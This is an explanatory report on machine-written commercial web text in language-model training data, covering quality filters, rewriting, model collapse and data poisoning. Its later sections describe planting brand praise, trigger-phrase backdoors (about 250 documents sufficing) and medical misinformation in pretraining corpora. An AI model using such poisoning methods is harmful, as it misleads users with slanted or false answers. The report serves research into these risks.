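The GneissWeb classifier gives the best reason to suspect that quality filters favour machine-written text. A program that learned only to tell Mixtral's prose from web prose would have correctly labelled nearly all of the 190,000 examples Mixtral wrote and the 200,000 bad examples, and gone wrong mainly on the 10,000 good web pages. It would have been about 97.5% accurate even though it had learned nothing about quality. The actual classifier may not have taken this shortcut, and IBM's team combined it with several other filters.

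A classifier trained on graded web pages has less opportunity to separate good examples from bad by their source, because both come from the web. It could still learn to favor machine-written prose if the model that graded the pages favored it.

In the most direct measurement, Zhang and colleagues scored texts with DCLM-Baseline's classifier alone, and 42.6% of the Poison Fountain documents cleared its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. On the FineWeb-Edu-style classifier, the Poison Fountain documents averaged 1.21 and FineWeb pages 1.14, both far below the pass mark of 3. The researchers suggest that the Poison Fountain documents scored higher on DCLM-Baseline's classifier because they are written in the style of documentation. If so, carefully written human documentation would have benefited too.

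Two other findings are compatible with a preference but don't establish one. The rise in FineWeb's educational scores since 2022 coincides with the spread of chatbots, but much else about the web changed in those years. He and Govindan applied Dolma's hand-written rules to English pages of at least 200 tokens. Of the pages crawled since 2020, 85% passed, compared with 79% of those from 2014. They did not report separate rates for machine-written and human-written pages from the same years.

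For commercial pages, subject matter may count for more than style. A classifier that scores pages for educational value will probably give a dehumidifier guide a low score whoever wrote it. A machine-written guide could score lower than the average human-written page, which might be about history or chemistry, but higher than a dehumidifier guide that a person wrote hastily. Whether classifiers favour machine prose may therefore depend on whether the comparison is with human-written pages in general or only with those on the same subject.

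So the suspicion is reasonable, particularly for classifiers whose good examples are mostly model output, but the evidence is limited. A better test could use the 1,172 copied sites with machine-written main text that He and Govindan made to train their own method. Scoring the original and machine-written versions with several classifiers would separate the effect of machine authorship from the effect of subject matter.

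### The machine-written share after filtering

The effect of any such preference on a corpus is easy to calculate. Let s be the machine-written share of pages before filtering, and r the survival rate of machine-written pages divided by that of human-written pages. Then:

share after filtering = s·r / (s·r + 1 − s)

A pipeline that keeps 10% of human-written pages and 15% of machine-written ones has an r of 1.5. If it starts with 100 pages, 24 of them machine-written (close to the August 2026 estimate), it keeps on average 7.6 human-written and 3.6 machine-written pages. The machine-written share rises from 24% to 32%.

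The table also shows a narrower group, the sites that were both mostly machine-written and clearly commercial. These made up roughly 6% of sites in He and Govindan's data and are assumed to make up the same share of pages.

| r | Starting from 24% | Starting from 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 3% |
| 1 | 24% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 9% |
| 3.8 | 55% | 20% |

No study has established r for commercial machine-written pages. The 3.8 in the last row is the ratio for the planted documentation under DCLM-Baseline's classifier and is not a forecast. Over complete pipelines, the planted documentation had an r of about 0.4 for FineWeb and 0.9 for C4, compared with other English pages. Compared with genuine documentation, its r for FineWeb was above 40.

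Strict filters make r very sensitive to small differences in score. Suppose the scores of human-written pages follow a bell curve and the pipeline keeps the top 10% of them. If machine-written pages score a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average, with the same spread, r is 1.5. If they score just over a third of a standard deviation lower, r is 0.5. If the pipeline instead kept half of the human-written pages, machine-written pages that scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher would have an r of only 1.2. Developers who filter hardest therefore have the most reason to measure r for their own classifiers.

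A finished corpus will usually contain less machine-written web text than the table suggests. The 24% describes one recent crawl, while developers combine many years of crawls, and the older ones contain almost none. Web pages are also only part of the training text. If they make up 46% of it, as in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and 32% of that web text is machine-written, then machine-written web text is 15% of the whole. That figure excludes text that developers deliberately generate with models.

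### Rewritten pages

Much of that deliberately generated text starts out as web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA rephrased two trillion tokens for an earlier corpus, Nemotron-CC. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens themselves, using a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

The model receives a page and an instruction, such as to rewrite the page as a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. To compare instructions, Niklaus and colleagues trained small models on 21 billion tokens each, half rewritten and half original, and averaged their results on 12 tests. The best original web corpus scored 13.77. Rewriting pages as tutorials raised the score to 14.30, and rewriting them as maths problems raised it to 15.31.

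Using a rewriting model with more than about a billion parameters gave no consistent benefit. The quality of the source pages also mattered little, as long as the original half of the mix was good. Both results make rewriting cheaper, and the second gives developers a reason to rewrite pages they would otherwise discard. A commercial guide that failed the quality classifier could therefore return to the corpus in rewritten form.

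Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of text in pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters, meant to make a model produce gibberish, survived in 1.2% of the documents, while claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%.

A good paraphraser will keep such a claim because it treats the claim as part of the paragraph's content. Of the 0.13% of planted comments that reach the corpus, about two-thirds would still carry their message after rewriting. Rewriting may also remove stylistic clues that a later filter or a human reader could have used to spot them. A sales pitch for a dehumidifier might reach the next model as an encyclopedic statement that the product is the quietest on the market.

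## What repeated training on model output does

A machine-written dehumidifier guide that survives filtering becomes training data for a new model, which publishers then use to write more guides. If each model's output leaves out a little of what was in its training data, the losses can build up. Researchers use the term model collapse for the loss of rare content and accuracy that can follow repeated training on model output. They disagree about how much of it to expect, partly because they study different versions of this cycle and partly because they define collapse differently.

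### Refitting a bell curve

The simplest case of repeated training uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) instead of a language model. Suppose noise measurements of 100 dehumidifiers have an average of 45 decibels and a standard deviation of 5. A researcher fits a bell curve to them by calculating the average and the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The researcher then discards the measurements, draws 100 new values from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats.

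If n is the number of samples, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) each round. This happens because the fitted average always sits in the middle of its own sample, so the samples lie slightly closer to it than to the average of the curve they came from. With n = 100, each round loses 1%. After 100 rounds:

(1 − 1/100)^100 ≈ 0.37

After 100 rounds, about 37% of the variance is left, and the standard deviation has fallen from 5 decibels to about 3. The loss is greatest among extreme values. At the start, one dehumidifier in 44 is louder than 55 decibels. If the average stayed at 45, only about one in 2,100 would be that loud by the end. But the average also drifts, typically by about 4 decibels, because each sample's average differs slightly from the previous one and nothing corrects the difference.

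Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n when they calculate a variance, which removes the expected shrinkage. Most runs still collapse, but a few in which the variance grows very large keep the average up. After 100 rounds, half of all runs have less than about 36% of their original variance left. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the outcome of a single run is what matters, since nobody can afford to train a long series of language models many times and average the results.

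Larger samples slow all of this down. With a million samples, 100 rounds remove only 0.01% of the expected variance, and training corpora hold trillions of tokens. But rare content can still disappear from a large corpus. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model reproduces the frequency of every fact perfectly. If the model generates a million new documents, the chance that none of them mentions the fact is again about 37%. Once a round has missed the fact, no later round can bring it back. A fact in ten of the million documents has only about one chance in 22,000 of disappearing in a round.

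Real models also make errors unrelated to sample size. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two sources of these errors: a model's limited ability to represent the data and imperfections in the training procedure.

### The experiment with OPT

The best-known test on a language model comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, Nature, 2024). *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in the 2023 preprint, in which Shumailov's team further trained OPT-125M, a small model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They then trained a sequence of models, each on text that the previous one had generated.

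The measure of damage was perplexity on real test text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Perplexity rose at first, then fell somewhat and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The later models increasingly produced text that the first model would have given a high probability, but they also produced some text that the first model would never have produced.

So the models got clearly worse, but they did not become useless. The test was also severe, because each model learned only from its predecessor's output. Shumailov's team also studied a partial refresh, in which a small fraction of the original data returns each round. This slowed the decline without preventing eventual collapse, according to Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*

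### Replacing data and accumulating it

Existing web data remains available after a model is trained, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared what happens when each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data with what happens when it is added to everything collected so far.

They worked out the difference for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs by giving each input a weight. The first model learns from T real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². In each later round, the latest model supplies the answers for T more examples, with fresh noise added. If every new batch replaces the old data, the error of the nth model is:

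error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved this formula, in which the error grows without limit. If the data accumulate instead, the error is:

error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 10 inputs, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After 100 rounds, the error is 10 if each round's data replaces the earlier data, and 0.16 if the new data is added to it.

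The results differ because a new batch has less influence when data accumulates than when each batch replaces the last. The tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the accumulated data when it arrives, so its noise has a tenth of the effect on the fitted weights, and a hundredth of the effect on the squared error, that it would have if it were the only training data, as it is with replacement.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then ran the comparison on language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. They used TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. They trained each new model from scratch after its predecessor had generated a new collection of the same size. When each new collection replaced the earlier data, the error on test stories rose from round to round for every model. After ten rounds, the smallest model wrote that "sharing is always easy to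 share her meal with her mom". When they kept the earlier data and added each new collection to it, the error stayed level or fell.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone could have explained the result. To check, the researchers replaced the original stories with a synthetic collection that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered as well as having more text.

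Image generators trained on photographs of faces did less well. Their error rose even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear.

The story experiment started with model output, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. It shows that models can stay close to a fixed starting collection, but these children's stories contain far fewer rare facts and unusual phrasings than human writing on the web.

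Training on web text falls between the two cases but is closer to accumulation, because developers combine old crawls with new ones. However, they train on a limited number of tokens, so newer text displaces some of the older text. Schaeffer and colleagues report that when researchers accumulated data but trained each model on only a sample of it, the error appeared to stabilise, although nobody had proved that it must.

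### When more data stop helping

Models can get worse even when there is a limit on their error. In the regression example, the hundredth model learns from 100 times as much data as the first, yet its error is 63% higher. If all the data had been real, its error would have fallen to about a hundredth of the first model's.

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the paper concludes that mixing in real data generally does not solve this problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

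Suppose, for example, that a dehumidifier runs at 40 decibels, and careful reviewers publish measurements that scatter around that figure. A language model wrote a tenth of all the pages about it, and those pages wrongly give 50. As the number of pages grows, the reviewers' random errors cancel out and the average of all the pages settles at 41. Adding more pages in the same mix would not bring the average closer to 40.

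If the next model learns the figure 41 and writes a tenth of the next collection of pages, however, the average of those pages is 40.1, and one round later it is 40.01. New measurements keep correcting the error as long as reviewers keep publishing them. The result in *Strong Model Collapse* is therefore most worrying where the same mistaken pages stay in the corpus, or where few people publish new evidence.

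### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Some researchers call any increase in error a collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Still others use the term to mean that output loses variety, that rare content disappears, or that models produce content unlike anything in the real data.

Researchers using these different definitions can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error of a model that generates faces doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

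Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming results depend on conditions that developers never create, above all deleting all earlier data. They say developers actually use more computing power and more data for each new model, filter the data better, and add synthetic text to real text. Under those conditions, they expect models to lose some rare content, though they cannot say how much or how fast, but they expect no catastrophic rise in error.

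The argument about speed uses a model similar to the example of facts in a million documents. Each round draws D documents and copies their frequencies, until only one kind of document remains. If there are N equally common kinds at the start, the expected number of rounds is proportional to D × log(N). There are roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, so developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse.

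This is a good reason not to fear total collapse, but rare facts can still be lost. If the new collection consists only of model output, a fact that appears once can disappear in the first round, whatever the size of the collection. In practice, such facts survive because developers keep the old text.

Two of the other assumptions fit commercial pages less well. Schaeffer and colleagues expect synthetic web text to improve as models improve, but a content farm has a reason to choose the cheapest model that can produce a passable page. They also expect filtering to raise quality, but the filters in current pipelines do not check facts. Schaeffer and one co-author, Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the paper does not independently confirm those results.

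### A steady supply of human-written text

Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no real data after the first round. People do keep publishing on the web, and several papers from 2026 examine how much their writing helps when a developer cannot tell it from model output.

Wang and colleagues study a loop in which every round adds new real data and new model output to everything that came before. They write α for the real share of each addition. They write p for the speed at which the model would learn from real data alone, meaning that its error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−p) with n examples. They prove that after t rounds, the distance between the model's output and the real distribution shrinks at least as fast as:

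t^(−min(p, α))

The guaranteed rate depends on the smaller of p and α, where α is the share of each addition that is real. If p is 0.5 and α is 0.75, the guaranteed rate is the same as without any synthetic data, and halving the guaranteed limit on the error takes four times as many rounds. If α is only 0.25, halving the limit takes 16 times as many rounds. The guarantee is slightly weaker when p and α are equal.

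The model still approaches the real distribution in both cases, which is more encouraging than the earlier theory. This result assumes that the human-written pages are a fair sample of what the model is supposed to learn. Wang and colleagues show that if those pages have a constant slant, the model converges to the slanted version. Many human-written product pages are also advertising, so keeping machine-written text out would not remove the slant.

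Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, give an exact answer for a simpler task, estimating an average. Each round brings a new batch of examples. Some come from the true source and the rest from a source centred on the previous estimate, and the new estimate is the plain average of everything so far. If s is the synthetic share of each batch after the first, and the expected squared error in the first round is 1, then the error in round t is:

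V(t) = ((t − 1 + s)/t)² × V(t − 1) + 1/t²

The first term is the error carried over from the previous round, and the second is the random error in the new batch. Applying the formula repeatedly gives these values:

| Synthetic share of each new batch | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.27 |
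| 100% | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The bottom row reproduces the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in which the error rises towards a limit. With any steady supply of real data, the error eventually falls, but synthetic examples still make it higher than it would be without them. Recognising and discarding the synthetic quarter in the second row would give an error of about 0.013 after 100 rounds instead of 0.019, despite leaving fewer examples.

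When the synthetic share is below one half, the error falls about as fast as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. At exactly half it falls slightly more slowly, and above half much more slowly. When the synthetic share is very high, giving extra weight to the first batch, which is all real, works better than a plain average.

Amin and colleagues found a sharper limit for learning to classify examples. The standard approach, which picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, can stall even on very simple problems once more than half of each new batch is synthetic. Suppose the previous model mislabels a certain group of examples, and 60 of the 100 new labels in that group come from the model while the other 40 are correct. The rule with the fewest mistakes matches the 60 and repeats the error. Amin and colleagues also constructed methods that keep learning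 at any level of contamination, but they ignored how much computing those methods would need.

Graphite's estimate that half of new English articles are machine-written coincides with this threshold. This is no reason to expect language models to stall now, because the theorem concerns simple classifiers that learn from their own earlier labels. Language models learn from many kinds of text, and curation changes the proportions.

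*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) analyzes a worst case in which a program sees sentences from an unknown language and has to produce new valid ones, while an opponent may add the program's own earlier output, including its mistakes, to the examples. If some fixed number of examples is enough for every language the program might face, the added output does no harm. If the number needed depends on the language, the opponent can sometimes make an otherwise solvable task impossible.

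Part of the defence is for the program to ignore its own earlier output. That would be much harder for a developer, because the web contains the output of many companies' models, much of it edited or paraphrased.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes models that learn from one another. In its analysis, a model collapses if errors can reach it, directly or through other models, from a model without a stable source of information. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can avoid collapse if the text comes from a stable model. Applied to the web, this suggests that the effect of training on a page depends on which model wrote it and what that model had learned from, as well as on whether a model wrote it at all.

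### Selection by ranking

Most of these studies feed an unselected sample of a model's output into the next round of training, but text on the web is selected at several stages. A publisher can generate hundreds of pages, drop the ones that earn nothing and write more like the ones that do. Search rankings influence which pages earn money, and crawling and filtering further narrow which pages reach the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the effect of human filtering to later research.

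Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues showed in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) that if people choose the outputs they prefer and the next model trains on those choices, the models' output drifts towards those preferences.

On the commercial web, ranking may do some of the choosing. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that ranked product lists make up 10% of the pages about household goods. Their odds are then 1 to 9, meaning one list for every nine other pages. If ranking and imitation raise those odds by half in each round, then after k rounds:

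odds = 1/9 × 1.5^k

The share of lists rises from 10% to 14%, 20%, 27%, 36% and then about 46% over five rounds, without a dramatic jump at any step. A larger corpus would reduce the random losses in the bell-curve example, but not this drift.

A steady supply of other text limits the drift, as it did with random errors. If half of each round's pages come from writers who ignore ranking, and 10% of their pages are still lists, the overall share of lists reaches only about 16% after five rounds and stays close to that.

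Nobody has measured how much ranking changes the odds from one generation of training text to the next, and its effect is unlikely to stay in one direction for long. In the Chinese network that Tang and colleagues studied, ranking-style titles spread, then became less common after a television programme exposed the practice. Selection can also help, because a verifier that kept only correct pages would push later models towards accuracy, and ordinary search ranking can favour pages that answer more questions.

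Text generation also involves selection, through a setting called temperature that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At a temperature of 1, the model follows its learned probabilities, and below 1 it favours likely words more. Suppose a model has learned to use one phrasing 60% of the time and another 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares both probabilities and rescales them to total 100%, so the more common phrasing appears 69% of the time. If the next model learns only from that output and runs at the same temperature, that share rises to 84%, and one round later to 96%. In the TinyStories experiment with replacement, error also rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

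Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, calculate how much human text would be enough to counteract this. Leaving out training errors, they describe the change in a model's probabilities θ as:

change in θ = (τ(θ) − θ) + μ(θ₀ − θ)

Here τ(θ) is the probabilities after the temperature setting is applied, θ₀ is the frequencies in human text, and μ is the ratio of new human text to new synthetic text. The first bracket moves the model towards its own most probable outputs, and the second moves it back towards the frequencies in human text.

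Marchi and colleagues prove that the model stays near a stable balance if μ, the ratio of real to synthetic data, is large enough. The required ratio is higher than earlier work implied, and it rises steeply as the rarest outcomes become rarer. Meeting it guarantees stability, but it is not an estimate of how much human text a developer needs. For a fair coin at a temperature of 1, for example, their condition requires more than eight real flips per synthetic flip. But the first bracket in their equation is zero in this case, so any steady supply of real flips pulls the model back to 50%.

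### Newer crawls and newer models

The 2024 FineWeb study looked for the effect in real crawls. Phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", rose steeply in crawls made after its release. Small models trained on individual crawls showed no sign of serious harm from the newest ones, but the study did not conclude that the AI text had helped.

This is useful evidence against a sudden decline, but it is old. The machine-written share of the web was much lower then, and the models had trained on only one generation of chatbot text. Standard benchmarks would also probably miss the loss of a rare fact or an unusual way of writing.

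In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published newer measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and give each model's log-perplexity on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training.

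Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14% a year. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also reports a falling curve for Anthropic's models.

The exact shape of OpenAI's curve is in some doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. The test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it, although the blog's author thinks this is unlikely.

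Even if the curve is accurate, it cannot show how machine-written web text affects a model, because OpenAI changed many things at once. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research together and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. Any of these changes could hide a decline caused by poorer web text. OpenAI may also have filtered out much of that text or used a smaller share of web pages, but it has not published the composition of its corpora.

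The timing also does not show how machine-written pages affect progress. The pages were already spreading from 2023 to 2025, when the curve was nearly flat, and they spread faster in 2026, when it became steep. Someone who looked at only one of these periods might conclude that the pages slowed progress or sped it up, depending on the period.

The test text is also a limitation because company code is very different from product guides, local history and most of the other writing that machine-written pages might displace. If earlier models wrote some of that code, that may also make it easier for newer models to predict. An average over all tokens mostly reflects common patterns, so a model's average could improve while the model loses rare facts.

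The curves make it very unlikely that web text has already made each new generation of leading models worse at prediction overall. But it could easily have slowed their improvement. If log-perplexity would have fallen by 0.17 a year on a cleaner corpus, the observed fall of 0.156 would still look like rapid progress. To measure the difference, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the machine-written pages and one with human-written pages in their place.

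## What commercial text can teach a model

A model can learn something harmful from commercial text in a single round of training, without the repeated training on model output that causes model collapse. It might repeat an error that dozens of sites have copied from one another, or favour a brand because the manufacturer has published so much praise of it. Researchers have also looked for less obvious damage, such as weaker reasoning or a reduced capacity to store useful facts.

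### Repetition and recall

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on the number of training documents that state it. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. The count is rough, since about 40% of the matching documents in a sample they checked by hand contained nothing relevant to the question. Even so, BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents matched and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

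People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again from scratch after deleting every matching document for a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching documents, which is good evidence that the documents themselves improve recall.

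Repetition should also teach a model false statements. Suppose three reviewers measure a dehumidifier at 40 decibels, and 20 machine-written guides give a wrong figure. Training moves a model towards giving each figure a probability equal to its share of the mentions. If every guide invents a different figure, each wrong one gets about 4% and the right one gets 13%, so 40 is still the most likely answer. If the same 20 guides all copy the figure 35 from one another, 35 gets 87%.

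In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models do better than this simple frequency matching. The training text contained 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give half the probability to the correct solution and divide the other half among all the possible wrong ones.

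When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time, while smaller models showed no such advantage. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule for each type of problem, the figure was 49%, so the advantage disappeared. One false rule that was constructed differently was an exception, at 56%. The models were tiny and the text was all mathematics, but the result fits the dehumidifier example, in which scattered errors do much less harm than copied ones.

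The way a page is written may also matter. For *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 further on biographies of 1,000 invented people that gave two conflicting versions of each person's details in different styles. The model then gave a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the social-media version in 61% of comparisons, and to the well-spelled version than to the misspelled one in 60%. In another model family, the advantage of newspaper style grew with model size. Models also favoured an invented source if its other claims agreed with most of the training text.

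Language models write clean, fairly formal prose by default, so a machine-written guide may have an advantage over a poorly spelled forum post, even if the post's author measured the product's noise. Getting all the ordinary facts right might also make a guide's one paid claim more credible, though nobody has tested this on product pages.

### A nonsense phrase

"Vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist, but by April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to two papers from the 1950s, which were digitised by software that joined words from neighbouring columns. The phrase turned up again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard laboratory technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by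 a single dot.

The researchers gave several models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it years later. The researchers compared what is known about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

This case involves real web text and widely used commercial models, which is rare in this research, but it does not show that the phrase came from commercial pages. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, investigators treat the phrase as a sign of paper mills, businesses that sell research papers, so money may have helped spread it. The test was also easy, because a model that completes a snippet of an old paper with the phrase might never use it elsewhere.

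Only a handful of known papers contained the phrase when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. A model may learn an error from a few copies if hardly anyone has written anything that contradicts it.

### Brand preference

To test whether planted praise changes a model, Graf and colleagues chose three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short texts, each containing a question about the two companies and an answer that favoured one of them. The favoured company was always the same, but the reasons varied from safety to cost. They mixed 40 of the texts into ordinary web pages, repeating them until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, and kept the other 20 for testing.

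They then trained models of five sizes from scratch, on about 40 tokens per parameter. For each test question, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the promoted company or to the same answer with the names swapped. Models that had seen no planted text chose the promoted company 52% to 55% of the time. After pretraining, the researchers gave every model instruction training, which teaches it to respond like an assistant, using examples with no planted text.

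The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

| Model size (parameters) | After pretraining, 0.001% | After pretraining, 0.01% | After pretraining, 0.1% | After instruction training, 0.001% | After instruction training, 0.01% | After instruction training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
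| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Planted text clearly changed the pretrained models, even when it made up only one token in 100,000. Instruction training then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate of planted text, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept about 14%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, the two or three points that remained could easily be due to chance.

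Those figures come from planted texts formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tried plain text with no labels, which is closer to a web page. The plain text worked about as well during pretraining, adding 18.2 points in the largest model, but that model showed no shift after instruction training.

This is fairly reassuring for leading commercial models, which are much larger and go through far more training after pretraining. But the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the trend might not continue in larger ones. The companies were also famous, and the web contains a lot of other text about Boeing. It may contain almost none about a little-known dehumidifier brand, so the same amount of praise could have a larger effect.

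How much text a real campaign would need depends on whether its share of the corpus matters or its total amount. The Chinese campaign for a bicycle brand that Tang and colleagues found used 1,185 articles, or about 1.2 million tokens at an assumed 1,000 tokens each. The lowest rate in the experiment, 0.001%, would require 59 million tokens in the Allen Institute's Dolma 3 Mix, about 50 times what the campaign would supply. But at that rate, the model with 709 million parameters was trained on only about 284,000 planted tokens, a quarter of the campaign's total.

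### A few hundred documents

The effect of one kind of planted text depends on how much of it there is, and hardly at all on its share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using larger corpora for larger models. The planted documents trained the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

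Planting 250 documents was enough to make the backdoor work at every model size, but planting 100 was not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

A content farm can easily produce 250 pages, but the result does not carry over directly to ordinary slanted text. A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so gibberish follows it nearly every time the model sees it, however large the corpus is. A claim about dehumidifiers is mixed in with everything else people have written about them. Suppose 250 pages call one brand the quietest and 2,250 name another, so the promoted brand has 10% of the pages. If the corpus and the number of opposing pages both grow twentyfold while the 250 stay fixed, the brand's share falls to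 about 0.6%.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured the effect of this kind of competition in *Layer of Truth*. They further trained finished models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. Some statements were true, and the rest gave a plausible wrong answer.

| False share of the statements | Answers that repeated the false claim |
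|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Above 55% |

Even when every statement was false, a sizeable minority of answers did not repeat the false claim, which suggests that earlier training still had some influence. Larger models were not safer, and the 7-billion-parameter model repeated the false claim most often, in about 64% of answers. The additional training covered only these facts, so the figures are weak evidence of how training on a full corpus would affect a model.

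The contrast with triggers is less sharp for new products and invented slogans. If a new product has no independent coverage, nearly everything the model reads about it comes from the manufacturer, so its name works rather like a trigger. The same is true of an invented slogan, such as the "one king and four queens" ranking in the bicycle campaign.

The experiment by Graf and colleagues also suggests that the amount of planted text can matter even for famous companies. The 709-million-parameter model at the lowest rate and the 65-million-parameter model at the middle rate were trained on similar amounts of planted text, about 284,000 and 260,000 tokens. Their shifts were also similar, at 11.1 and 9.5 points, although the larger model had ten times as much other text for each planted token. Perhaps the other text did little to counteract the planted text, because few ordinary web pages directly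 address whether Boeing is better than Airbus. Larger models may also learn more from each copy.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that a commercial model goes through. In a related experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Other researchers planted false claims without any trigger. In a 2025 study, Alber and colleagues inserted false medical information into a popular training corpus. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises the study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing or adding 0.001% of the data increased harmful completions by 4.8% on prompts designed to draw them out. The models'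 scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on real misinformation collected from Facebook and compared them with models trained on matching truthful text. The false claims affected the models' responses on the topic generally. The Facebook posts are closer to what a crawler might collect than most of the text in these experiments, although they are not product pages.

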